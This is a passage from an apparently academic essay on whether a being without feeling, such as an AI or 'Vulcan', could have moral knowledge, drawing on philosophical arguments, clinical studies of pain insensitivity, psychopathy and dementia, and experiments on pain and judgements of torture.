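Semler's main opponent is Carissa Véliz, who applies the idea of a zombie to morality in *Moral zombies* (2021). Her moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends as we do, but never feel sympathy or remorse. She thinks algorithms are already a limited kind of moral zombie, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail without feeling anything. She argues that neither moral zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents.

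One of Véliz's reasons is that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing from experience what pain is. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She says that sentience gives people an "internal moral lab". When we think about doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and we smile or flinch. For an AI that feels nothing, values would be at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

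Semler replies that a non-conscious agent can want other people to be well off. If it also believes that moving its foot will make the woman better off, it can move its foot for that reason. Humans often feel moved by moral reasons, but they can also decide without that feeling, and sometimes they have to resist a feeling that would lead them to act wrongly.

This seems right about the foot. If the physician who has never felt pain moved because she cared about the woman, she would surely be responding to the woman's reason. But Véliz also says that people need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can want to help a woman in labour, and some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. The physician has at least felt fear and grief, whereas a moral zombie has felt nothing.

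Véliz also follows Hume in thinking that beliefs cannot move us to act morally without sentiments. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people always act for their own pleasure. If we sometimes help others just because it is right, she argues, moral motives need not involve feelings. But a man who pulls a child out of a pond may be moved by pity without aiming to make himself feel better, so Hume could be right about what moves us even if people don't always act for their own pleasure. Even if Hume is right, it doesn't follow that a being without sentiments is ignorant of anything.

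Semler has two objections to the idea that a little experience of feeling gives people the understanding they need. First, Mel has been sad, but it doesn't follow that she understands depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that she does. Second, people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine how an octopus feels. Semler concludes that our moral understanding does not come from extrapolating from our own experience.

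Neither example is decisive. Mel's sadness could help her understand that depression is bad, even if it doesn't tell her what depression is like. People who worry about octopuses assume that whatever an octopus feels when it is injured is unpleasant, and they may know what "unpleasant" means only from their own experience. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative.

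She therefore asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why feeling something bad would help someone understand morality more broadly. Hewitt's theory offers an answer to the second question. If all bad experiences share a felt quality, anyone who has had one knows something about all of them. The first question is harder for Véliz, because she would have to say what mistakes a being would make if it knew that pain was bad and reasoned well from there.

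Véliz gives two examples of moral failure: an algorithm that advertises low-quality, expensive colleges to vulnerable people and will never wonder whether this is right, and a killer robot that cannot become a pacifist. But these systems each have one narrow task, which may be why they cannot question it. She answers that greater intelligence would not help, because almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. That is a good reason not to expect intelligent machines to be kind, but a machine with cruel goals might still know they were cruel. Véliz also worries that people will blame algorithms for harm and excuse the designers. This is a sensible worry about responsibility, but it does not affect what an algorithm could know.

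### Whether "wrong" is like "red"

In *Robots and the Limits of Morality* (2016), the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that moral emotions are necessary for a full grasp of the concept of wrongness. In his comparison with colour, as Semler explains it, a blind woman has a device that gives her the frequency of the light from anything she touches. She can work out most of what sighted people can about colours, but Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp how colours are connected with moods such as calmness, because these connections depend on how the colours look. Likewise, he thinks that someone without moral emotions could not grasp certain things about wrongness.

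Semler replies that it is too demanding to say the woman lacks the concept of red just because she cannot make a few inferences, since even Mary seems to have this concept before she first sees red. She adds that the woman can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and could guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. Finally, she says we should not assume a non-conscious being would use the word "wrong" incorrectly, because a philosophical zombie would use it just as humans do.

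The first two replies are persuasive, but the zombie is a poor example. If it burned its hand, it would say "I'm in agony", as we would. If "agony" means a feeling, this would be false, so the zombie would be using the concept as humans do but less accurately. Semler would do better to rely on her robot, which could correctly say it felt nothing.

On a more plausible version of Rodogno's view, to call an act wrong is to say that guilt or anger about it would be appropriate. But someone might be able to judge this without feeling either emotion. A woman who has never been jealous can tell that her brother's jealousy is misplaced if she knows his wife was at work all evening. She does need some idea of what jealousy is about, and a reasoner without feeling would need the same for guilt. Even if this version succeeded, it would not count against the moral understanding of someone who had felt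 guilt and anger but never physical pain.

### Whether morality fits into rules

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to weapons that would choose their own targets. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. For example, soldiers must not shoot an enemy who is surrendering, but no list could describe every way a frightened person might try to surrender.

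Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Humans don't judge by following a rulebook, and a non-conscious agent wouldn't have to either. This is a good reply, but learning from examples has its own problems. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that machines may draw the wrong lessons from moral examples because they don't share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which lets humans draw the right ones. For example, a girl whose mother tells her off for hitting her brother with a spoon doesn't conclude that she should have used a fork. Suffering is part of human life, but so are families, work and jokes, and a Vulcan that grew up among humans would share much of this. If Graff is right, the machine may go wrong because it lacks a life among people, and not specifically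 because it doesn't suffer.

Purves and colleagues also object that such weapons could not act for the right reasons, even when they did the right thing. They compare the weapons to a sociopathic soldier who does not care about the harm he does. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he killed only legitimate targets. But his motives, rather than any ignorance, may explain this unease. Purves and colleagues suppose that he cannot appreciate moral reasons, but they acknowledge that the evidence also fits the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts and are not moved by them.

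### An all-knowing being that cannot suffer

Many theologians have held that God knows everything and cannot suffer. These beliefs conflict if only those who have suffered can know what suffering is. Thomas Aquinas, who held both, wrote in the *Summa Theologiae* that God knows evil things by knowing good things, just as we know darkness through light. This is plausible for blindness, which is an absence of sight, but less so for pain, which seems to be more than an absence of comfort.

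In *Omnisubjectivity* (2013), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski instead thinks that an all-knowing being must grasp every conscious state of every creature from that creature's point of view, including what it is like for Mary to see red. Her model is human empathy, in which a person has something like a copy of a friend's grief but remains aware that the grief is the friend's. God's copy would be perfect and would include sensations and thoughts as well as emotions. God would have to grasp a torturer's pleasure in this way too, but someone who empathises with a state need not approve of it.

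Whether such a God suffers depends on whether a perfect copy of agony hurts. If it does, God suffers along with every creature and so is not an example of knowledge without suffering. Gularte would presumably say the copy hurts, since he thinks a less unpleasant state cannot represent how bad a victim feels. If the copy doesn't hurt, it is possible to know exactly what suffering is like without suffering.

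In principle, people might be able to know what pain feels like without having suffered, even if suffering is the only way they learn it in practice. David Lewis thought that experience was the best teacher, but he allowed that sufficiently precise brain surgery could give someone the same knowledge. If a surgeon gave a woman a vivid false memory of burning her hand, she would know what a burn feels like without ever having had one.

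The theological question is mainly about knowing what suffering is *like*. Aquinas held that God knows evils are evil without feeling them, and few believers have thought that God must suffer to know that cruelty is wrong. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they have other reasons for believing that God knows everything. But it suggests that many people have found it quite easy to conceive of moral knowledge without suffering.

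### Surgery on newborns

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. The babies commonly received a drug that paralysed their muscles, so they could not move or cry. In 1985, doctors in Washington opened the chest of a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, to close a blood vessel near his heart. They gave him a paralysing drug and nothing for the pain, and he died some weeks later. When his mother Jill found out and complained, the anaesthetist told her that nobody had ever shown that premature babies feel pain.

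Doctors had several reasons for this practice. Some believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain and that crying and flinching were only reflexes. Some thought that pain hardly mattered if the baby would not remember it. Many also feared that anaesthetics would kill small, sick babies, which was a reasonable fear at the time.

In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and two colleagues published a randomised trial in *The Lancet* with sixteen premature babies who needed the same operation as Jeffrey. All received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a paralysing drug. Half also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had much larger increases in adrenaline and other stress hormones, and more complications after the operation. Later that year, the American Academy of Pediatrics said that doctors should not withhold anaesthesia from babies solely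 because of their age. The trial and campaigns by parents such as Jill Lawson helped to change practice.

Nearly all the doctors had felt pain, but this did not enable them to recognise it in the babies. So having felt pain is not enough to make someone notice other people's pain, let alone treat them well. The knowledge claim is only that suffering is necessary, so this does not refute it. Most of the doctors knew that pain was bad, and those who thought that babies couldn't feel it were wrong about a fact. But those who dismissed the pain because the babies would forget it seem to have made a moral mistake. Having felt pain did not prevent this mistake, although few of them would have agreed to the same operation on the same terms.

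A reasoner without feeling could have read the hormone levels in the trial as well as any doctor, and it could have recognized that the complications were a reason to give fentanyl even if the babies felt nothing. But the hormones are not themselves pain, and they also rise during hard exercise. One reason to take the rise as a sign of pain is that it also occurs in adults who say they are hurting. The reasoner could learn this without having been hurt, but the people it learned from must have felt pain.

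Ordinary sympathy would also have led to the right answer. Most people find a baby's screams hard to bear and assume the baby is in pain, and they did so long before anyone measured babies' adrenaline. This supports the aid claim, but the doctors had learned in training to distrust this reaction, and sympathy was no use when a baby was paralysed and silent.

### Promises, fairness and rights

How much of ethics a reasoner without feeling would miss depends partly on how much of it is about suffering. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, discusses a man who promises a dying friend on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows about the promise, and after his rescue the man gives the money to a hospital instead. Smart thinks the man did the right thing, but many people think he wronged his friend. If they are right, the wrong cannot be that his friend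 suffered, because his friend was dead.

Some unfair acts don't cause suffering either. Suppose an examiner changes the marks so that his nephew gets the last place at a medical school. He has treated the candidate who should have got it unfairly, even if she never finds out and is happy as an architect. Rights also protect people from more than suffering. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines someone who gets into your house while you are out, naps in your bed, and leaves everything as he found it. He had no right to be there, even if you never find out.

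A Vulcan could understand all these wrongs, perhaps partly from its own experience. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can make its life go better or worse. If he is right, people could wrong a Vulcan by lying to it or by preventing it from pursuing its goals. It could then know these wrongs at first hand without ever having felt bad about them.

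Sinhababu and Hewitt would say that promises, fairness and rights matter only because of their effects on people's experiences. If they are right, and if only someone who has suffered can know that suffering is bad, a Vulcan could not know why any of these matter. But most philosophers think people can wrong each other without making anyone's experiences worse. If that is true, the wide version of the knowledge claim is false even if the narrow version is true.

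Still, suffering often affects how important a promise or a right is. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break that promise if a man with a crushed hand needs a lift to hospital, but not if a man who has run out of milk needs a lift to the shop. To see the difference, a Vulcan would need to know roughly how bad it is to have a crushed hand. It could learn this from people who have injured their hands, but without that information it might go to lunch instead of helping the injured man.

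## Clinical cases of people who lack pain or emotional response

Some real people, like the imaginary physician, have never felt pain, and psychologists have tested people with this condition. Other conditions leave people with pains that don't bother them, or with little emotional response to the suffering of others. None of these people are Vulcans, because they all have some pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but each group lacks something that at least one philosopher has thought necessary for understanding morality.

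### Growing up without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare genetic disorders, are born unable to feel physical pain, although they can usually feel touch and the position of their limbs, and often temperature. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman et al., 2026) describes several genetic causes. Some patients have mutations in the gene SCN9A that disable a channel nerve cells use to send pain signals. Others never develop the nerves needed to feel pain and also cannot sweat. At one hospital, 35 patients who could neither feel pain nor sweat had 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013, largely because they kept injuring themselves and nobody noticed until late.

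People who cannot feel pain have to learn from others to avoid injuries that most children learn to avoid because they hurt. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers when she was teething and showed no distress at the injuries. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but she reacted so little that doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks. By the age of five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her not to and reasoned with her. She could therefore learn that she had a reason to protect her fingers without ever feeling pain in them.

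The disorder affects nerves outside the brain, and there is no sign that it protects people from fear, grief or despair. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a woman in her early twenties with an SCN9A mutation who entered a psychiatric ward after an overdose and repeated self-harm. She heard voices, and while there she scalded herself so badly that she needed treatment in a burns unit, yet she showed hardly any sign of pain. The report is about managing risk and does not measure how unhappy she was, but she had very probably suffered. So people with this condition, like the physician, can test only how much bodily pain matters to understanding morality.

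A Scottish patient seems to have suffered much less. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that this 66-year-old woman needed only paracetamol after hand surgery that is normally very painful. She often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed she had hurt herself. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

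She is still not a Vulcan. She is cheerful, so she has pleasant feelings, and a dose of morphine once gave her severe nausea for two days. The questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, so her scores do not show that she has never grieved. Habib and colleagues were looking for the genetic cause of her condition and do not mention testing her moral judgement. She would be an excellent person to test for whether a life with almost no pain or fear leaves someone unable to see that suffering is bad.

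### Judging how much other people hurt

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked whether people who cannot feel pain can tell when others are in pain. They compared twelve patients with congenital insensitivity to pain with people who feel pain normally. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the tasks. Participants read descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated from 1 to 10 how painful they would be. They also judged pain from people's faces and watched clips from a website of amateur accident videos, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a gymnast falling from a bar. The clips did not show the victims' faces or include their cries.

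The patients did as well as the others with the written descriptions, and almost as well with the faces. But they gave lower pain ratings to the accidents in the clips, their ratings varied more, and the clips upset them less. One explanation is that people often talk about how much a dentist's drill hurts, but rarely about how much it hurts to fall forward on a treadmill. If so, the patients had learned a great deal about pain from what other people say and do, but had trouble working it out for themselves.

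A defender of the understanding claim might have predicted this difficulty with new cases. But the patients were judging how much something hurt, which is a question of fact, and they erred only in degree. They may not have been wrong at all. Nobody had asked the skateboarder how much his back hurt, so the patients' answers could only be compared with the guesses of people who feel pain normally, some of whom may have exaggerated.

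Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings for both the faces and the clips, while the other participants showed no such connection. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people do not need ordinary experience of pain to recognise it in others or empathise with them, but that without it they may greatly underestimate others' pain unless they are very empathic. They contrast their results with Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, whose hero is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilful but unfeeling surgeon. A correlation among twelve people is weak evidence. It may also reflect how the patients wanted to appear, because someone who likes to think of herself as sympathetic might give high answers on both the questionnaire and the pain ratings.

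Three years later Nicolas Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen other people as they looked at injuries and at faces in pain. Both groups showed activity in the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions associated with pain (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). Many neuroscientists had thought such activity showed that observers simulate other people's pain with the circuits they use to feel their own. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the patients had never felt pain.

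Danziger's team suggest that the activity reflects how upsetting the images are. The same regions respond to grief and social exclusion, so Jarrett thinks the patients may have drawn on emotional pain they had felt themselves. Hewitt would expect this to work, since she thinks all bad experiences share a felt quality. But the patients did not empathise in quite the same way as the other participants. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions that people use to take another person's perspective, but only among the patients. Only the other participants showed a link between activity in the insula and mid-cingulate and greater bodily arousal. The scans cannot show how well the patients understood what they saw, since a region that responds to both pain and grief could be active for many reasons.

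Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these patients' moral judgement. Judging how much a fall hurts is different from judging whether it is wrong to push someone, or how much risk a builder may impose on his workers to save money. The results do suggest that a nurse with the condition might give too little morphine to a patient who lay still and did not complain. But the doctors who operated on newborns made a worse mistake of the same kind, even though most of them had felt plenty of pain.

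### Pain that people do not mind

In 1928 the psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from blunt all over her body but was indifferent to painful stimuli, a condition they called asymbolia for pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about thirty reported cases since then. The best-known are six patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. They could recognise that a stimulus was painful but hardly reacted to it, and they were also indifferent to threats.

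Surgeons sometimes produced a similar indifference on purpose. In 1948, C. D. Hawkes and Nicholas Gotten reported on ten dying patients who had been given lobotomies (operations on the frontal lobes) because nothing else relieved their pain. They found that the patients noticed some pain when they thought about it but "expressed indifference to it" (quoted in Goldstick 2023, *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*). Unlike people with asymbolia, lobotomised patients still pull away from pinches and pinpricks, according to *When Pain Isn't Painful* in The Philosophers' Magazine.

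If these patients really feel pain, the sensory part of pain is not what makes it bad, as Brady, Kahane and Hewitt would all expect. This makes the physician's ignorance look less serious. She has never felt burning or stabbing sensations, but these may be the parts of pain that don't matter morally, and she knows unpleasantness from fear and grief.

It is less clear what the patients have lost. Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007) made asymbolia well known among philosophers, thought that their pain lacked its usual unpleasant and motivating component. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which would explain why they ignore threats as well as pinpricks. Grahek's interpretation fits the view that badness is part of how pain feels. Klein's might fit the view that pain is bad because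 of our attitudes, since he allows that the patients may have much the same pain as other people but relate to it differently.

Both interpretations assume that the patients are in pain. In *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, Griffith and Kind (2023) think the clinical evidence does not support this assumption. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) find their reasons weak, but add that nobody can settle the dispute without deciding what kind of neurological condition asymbolia is. Similar disagreements arose over soldiers whom the anaesthetist Henry Beecher met at the battle of Anzio. Many denied that their extensive wounds hurt, yet complained like anyone else when someone clumsily stuck a needle in them. The pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey found the idea of "nonpainful pain" paradoxical, so they concluded that these men felt no pain from their wounds.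 Goldstick sympathises with Melzack and Casey, and thinks a sensation must be aversive to count as pain in the ordinary sense.

The evidence is also poor. In Berthier's patients, the damage often extended beyond the insula. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no later study has reproduced the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia, and its patient found pain unpleasant despite damage to the insula, the cingulate cortex and the amygdala. Lobotomy could make people indifferent to almost everything, so their lack of concern about pain may not reveal much about pain in particular.

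All these people had also felt ordinary pain for years before their illness or operation, and could presumably remember minding it. A patient with asymbolia who could still explain why it is wrong to burn someone would show that a person can understand morality while unable to mind pain. That would be evidence against Gularte's view that people understand suffering fully only while they feel something like it. But the case reports mainly describe how patients react to pinpricks and threats, and include little about what the patients think about morality.

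### Psychopathy and moral rules

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include little empathy, little guilt and weak attachment to other people. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, a review of research on moral judgement, reports that people with psychopathy show weaker bodily responses to others' distress and are worse at recognising sad and frightened faces. They can usually work out what others are thinking when the task does not involve emotions. They also feel pain, boredom and frustration themselves. They therefore resemble Caligula more than the physician, and studying them can show whether someone who has suffered but is unmoved by others' suffering can still know right from wrong.

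The psychologist James Blair (1995) tested this with a distinction most children can draw before they start school. Children think it is fine to talk in class if a teacher allows it, but they think hitting is wrong even if she allows it. Psychologists call hitting a moral transgression and talking a conventional one. Blair thought that children learn the difference because a victim's distress upsets them, so he expected psychopaths not to learn it. He told ten psychopathic and ten other inmates of British high-security hospitals stories about both kinds of transgression, including one about a child hitting another child and one about a boy who wore a skirt to school.

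The other inmates drew the distinction, but the psychopaths generally did not. They were also less likely to mention the victim when they explained why an act was wrong. However, they said that both hitting and talking in class would be wrong even with a teacher's permission, whereas Blair had expected them to say that permission would make both acceptable. He suggested that they were trying to show how much they respected rules because they wanted to be released. If he is right, which is plausible, his results may reflect less what the psychopaths knew than what they wanted the staff to believe.

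Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the task to remove the incentive to look virtuous. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that most people considered half of these acts wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them to say which ones. Anyone who called every act wrong would get only half the answers right. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

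A prisoner could pass this test by knowing what other people consider wrong, as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids. Blair's task has the same weakness, because a person who wanted to look normal could give the answers he expected others to give.

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) used moral dilemmas instead. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* gives a typical example, in which enemy soldiers will find and kill you and some of your neighbours unless you smother a crying baby. Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups thought it less acceptable to harm someone through physical contact than less directly, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers was the same as everyone else's. The paper's title, *Psychopaths know right from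 wrong but don't care*, goes somewhat further than the results, because people can give the same answer for different reasons, and with only 14 psychopaths the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In 2018 the psychologist Julia Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with more than 4,000 participants. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly different moral judgements, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.16, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Some differences are also not signs of ignorance. Many researchers have used dilemmas like the one about the baby, and someone who would smother the baby to save more lives gives the same answer as a convinced utilitarian.

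### Whether philosophers have overstated the findings

Blair's study of twenty inmates had a large influence on philosophy. In 2002 Shaun Nichols used the finding to argue against moral rationalism, roughly the view that moral judgement comes from reason. He argued that psychopaths reason about as well as other people, so if they fail to grasp morality, their lack of emotional response must be the cause. Neil Levy argued that psychopaths are not fully responsible for what they do because they cannot tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

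Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths (2017) argue that philosophers writing about psychopaths have relied too much on a few striking results and clinical anecdotes and neglected contrary evidence. Their criticism seems justified for the distinction between moral and conventional rules, because Blair's sample was small and the larger study by Aharoni and colleagues did not find the same overall deficit.

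Even healthy adults do not always draw the distinction as neatly as the task requires. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked people about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more people accepted the whipping if it had happened three hundred years ago, when it was customary, than if it happened today. Whipping harms the sailor either way, so these people treated a harmful act as something that custom could permit, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that they don't understand morality.

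Philosophers on the other side have also been too confident. Aharoni and colleagues did not show that psychopaths understand morality as well as other people do, and the fact that Blair's psychopaths so rarely mentioned the victims still suggests that they may not. A man who knows that hitting is wrong only as an item on a list of forbidden things could answer most of the researchers' questions correctly. He would do badly on some of Hills's six abilities, because he could not say why hitting is wrong. Asking psychopaths to explain their verdicts and extend them to unfamiliar victims would test moral understanding better than asking them to sort acts into two groups.

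Studying psychopaths would not show whether suffering is necessary for moral knowledge, because psychopaths have suffered. But if they do have moral knowledge, people can know that cruelty is wrong without being distressed by it.

### Autism and the sense of duty

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that psychopaths' lack of empathy cannot be what makes them morally indifferent. According to the research she relied on, autistic people also lack empathy, because they have trouble imagining what others think and feel. Yet many of them care a great deal about doing right. They may painstakingly work out how their actions affect others, and follow moral rules more strictly than most people. Kennett thought that this concern came from a Kantian respect for reasons and duty, and that psychopaths lacked this respect.

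Elisa Aaltola, in *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (2014), replies that "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling or being moved by it. She argues that psychopaths have only cognitive empathy, whereas autistic people have affective empathy even though they may have trouble with the cognitive kind. If so, autistic people are not an example of moral concern without affective empathy. Aaltola thinks affective empathy is the baseline for moral agency and that reasoning builds on it.

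Experiments support her claim about autism. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues (2008) showed photographs of people in emotional situations to seventeen adults with Asperger syndrome and eighteen others. The autistic adults were worse at saying what the people in the photographs felt, but they reported as much concern for them as the other adults did. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of eighteen autistic and eighteen other adults while a companion received painful stimulation. A weaker response in the insula was associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, and not with autism itself. Alexithymia affects about half of autistic people, according to a 2019 review by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues, so earlier researchers could easily have mistaken its effects for those of autism.

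Even the first half of Aaltola's distinction may be unfair to autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other. If an autistic woman's face does not show distress in the usual way, her colleagues may not notice that she is upset, but nobody concludes that her colleagues lack empathy.

Kennett's argument therefore fails as it stands, because it relies on a mistaken belief about autism. But her observation about how some autistic people reason is still relevant. Suppose an autistic man doesn't notice that his colleague is close to tears. Someone tells him that her father has died, and he works out that she probably wants company at lunch. Feeling may make him want to help, as Aaltola would say, but he learned of her grief from words and decided what to do by thinking. A reasoner without feeling would have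 to learn about people's needs in the same way. The example does not show that such a reasoner could succeed, since the man has known sadness himself.

People with alexithymia have trouble naming their feelings but still have them, and may suffer badly from anxiety without being able to say what is wrong. Alexithymia may therefore not be a better example than autism of moral judgement without much feeling. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links it with less concern for others and a greater willingness to harm one person in order to save several. The paper also distinguishes two roles that empathy may play when someone hurts another person. It helps an observer notice that something morally important is happening, and it moves her to respond. Someone with alexithymia might therefore miss some wrongs altogether.

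### Losing emotional response

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and changes people's personality. An affectionate husband may become cold and rude, and indifferent when his wife is ill. Early loss of empathy is one of the symptoms doctors use to diagnose the disease. Because these patients had normal emotions for most of their lives, studying them can help show whether moral knowledge survives when emotional response fades.

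In *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia*, Baez, Manes and colleagues (2014) studied 37 patients in the early stages of the disease and 30 healthy people. Participants watched short animated scenes. In some, one person hurt another on purpose, for example by stepping on their toe. In others the harm was accidental, and a few scenes were harmless. Participants said whether the act was deliberate, how sad they felt for the victim, how wrong the act was and how much punishment it deserved. Four patients could not do the task.

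The patients felt less concern for the victims than healthy participants did, and their moral ratings also differed. But the differences in moral judgement appeared to depend on other problems, such as poorer planning and self-control and trouble reading emotions and intentions. When the researchers took these into account, only the difference in concern remained. The patients were also worse at recognising accidents, which would probably lead anyone to judge harmless clumsiness too harshly, regardless of how much they feel.

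The patients' knowledge of social rules seemed intact. When asked 22 questions about what is acceptable in front of an acquaintance, they wrongly approved of bad behaviour about as rarely as the others did. This suggests that people can keep their knowledge of rules when they lose concern for others. However, the questions are mostly about manners, and a man could remember not to pick his nose in company but no longer understand why cruelty is wrong. The comparison is also flawed, because Baez and colleagues describe the groups as matched for age, but by their own figures the patients were eleven years older on average.

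Mario Mendez and colleagues found something similar in 2005. Their patients with frontotemporal dementia still knew common moral rules, but they were more willing than healthy people, or people with Alzheimer's disease, to say they would push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. It seems that the thought of pushing a man to his death no longer bothered them, although this does not show that their answer was wrong. A utilitarian might say that the disease had removed a prejudice and improved their judgement, but this seems less likely.

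Brain damage in infancy may harm moral understanding more than similar damage in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose frontal brain injuries occurred before they were sixteen months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. They reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children, mainly considering how to avoid punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain what is right. This may be because people need normal emotional responses to learn morality, but not to remember it.

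If this is correct, it supports the aid claim more than the knowledge claim, because it concerns how human children normally learn and does not rule out other ways of learning. It also relies heavily on two people, whose injuries may have made it harder for them to learn from their mistakes in general. Both could feel pain and had presumably cried as often as other children, so a lack of suffering was not what held them back.

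## Experiments and surveys on how pain changes moral judgement

People who were born unable to feel pain, or who lost their emotional responses through illness, differ from other people in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference affects their moral judgement. Psychologists can avoid this problem by causing mild pain to half of a group of ordinary volunteers, or by giving half of them a painkiller, and then comparing the two halves' answers to moral questions. If the halves are chosen at random, a reliable difference in their answers must come from the treatment.

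Pain could affect how sympathetic people feel, what judgements they make, and how accurate those judgements are. Imagine a magistrate with toothache who has to sentence a woman for stealing painkillers. She may feel sorrier for the woman than she would on another day, and she may also give her a lighter sentence. A questionnaire can measure the magistrate's sympathy, and anyone can compare her sentence with the ones she usually gives. But the aid claim requires pain to make her judgement more accurate, not just kinder, and nobody can show that it did without some independent way to tell what the right sentence was.

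### Judging torture while in pain

International law defines torture partly by how severe the pain or suffering is, so officials who decide whether an interrogation method is torture have to estimate how much it hurts. In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein tested whether people's own pain affects such decisions. In four experiments, people feeling a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely to call it torture, or unethical, than people who were not in pain.

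In one experiment, part-time business students with daytime jobs judged sleep deprivation either at the start of a long evening class or at the end, when they were tired. In another, people judged whether it was acceptable to expose prisoners to cold. Some answered with an arm in ice water, some had taken their arm out of ice water some minutes earlier, and the rest had used room-temperature water. Those with an arm still in the ice water judged the method most harshly. Those whose arms had warmed up again answered much like those who had used room-temperature water.

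This last result is some evidence against the view that past suffering gives people lasting insight. If the memory of ice water has so little effect after a few minutes, a judge who was once very cold as a student may be no better at assessing a freezing cell than a colleague who never was. Gularte thinks people understand an experience best while it is vivid in their minds. The result could fit his view, but only if these people's memories of the cold had already faded.

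The groups may have differed because people in pain overestimated how much the methods hurt, because the others underestimated it, or both. Nordgren and his colleagues designed their fourth experiment to find out, and concluded that people who are not in pain underestimate pain. Because they could not torture anyone, their evidence came from much milder pains than prisoners suffer. It is reasonable to guess that someone who underestimates a few minutes of cold will also underestimate a night of it, but nobody has tested this.

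If they are right, pain made these people's verdicts more accurate, as the aid claim requires. But the pain corrected a mistake about how much something hurts. The business students presumably all agreed that it is wrong to torture people. The tired ones understood better how bad it is to be kept awake, which is a fact about sleep deprivation, and they could apply a moral principle they already held.

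In a law article on the same research, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue that people who assess interrogation methods are hardly ever cold, hungry or frightened at the time, and that the law's working idea of torture is therefore too narrow. In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, Loewenstein recommends defining torture very broadly to make up for the bias. He thinks we cannot rely on our emotions here and says, "We have to use our intellect." Even a judge who had never been cold could follow this advice if others told her how far to correct.

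### A hand in ice water and a stolen drug

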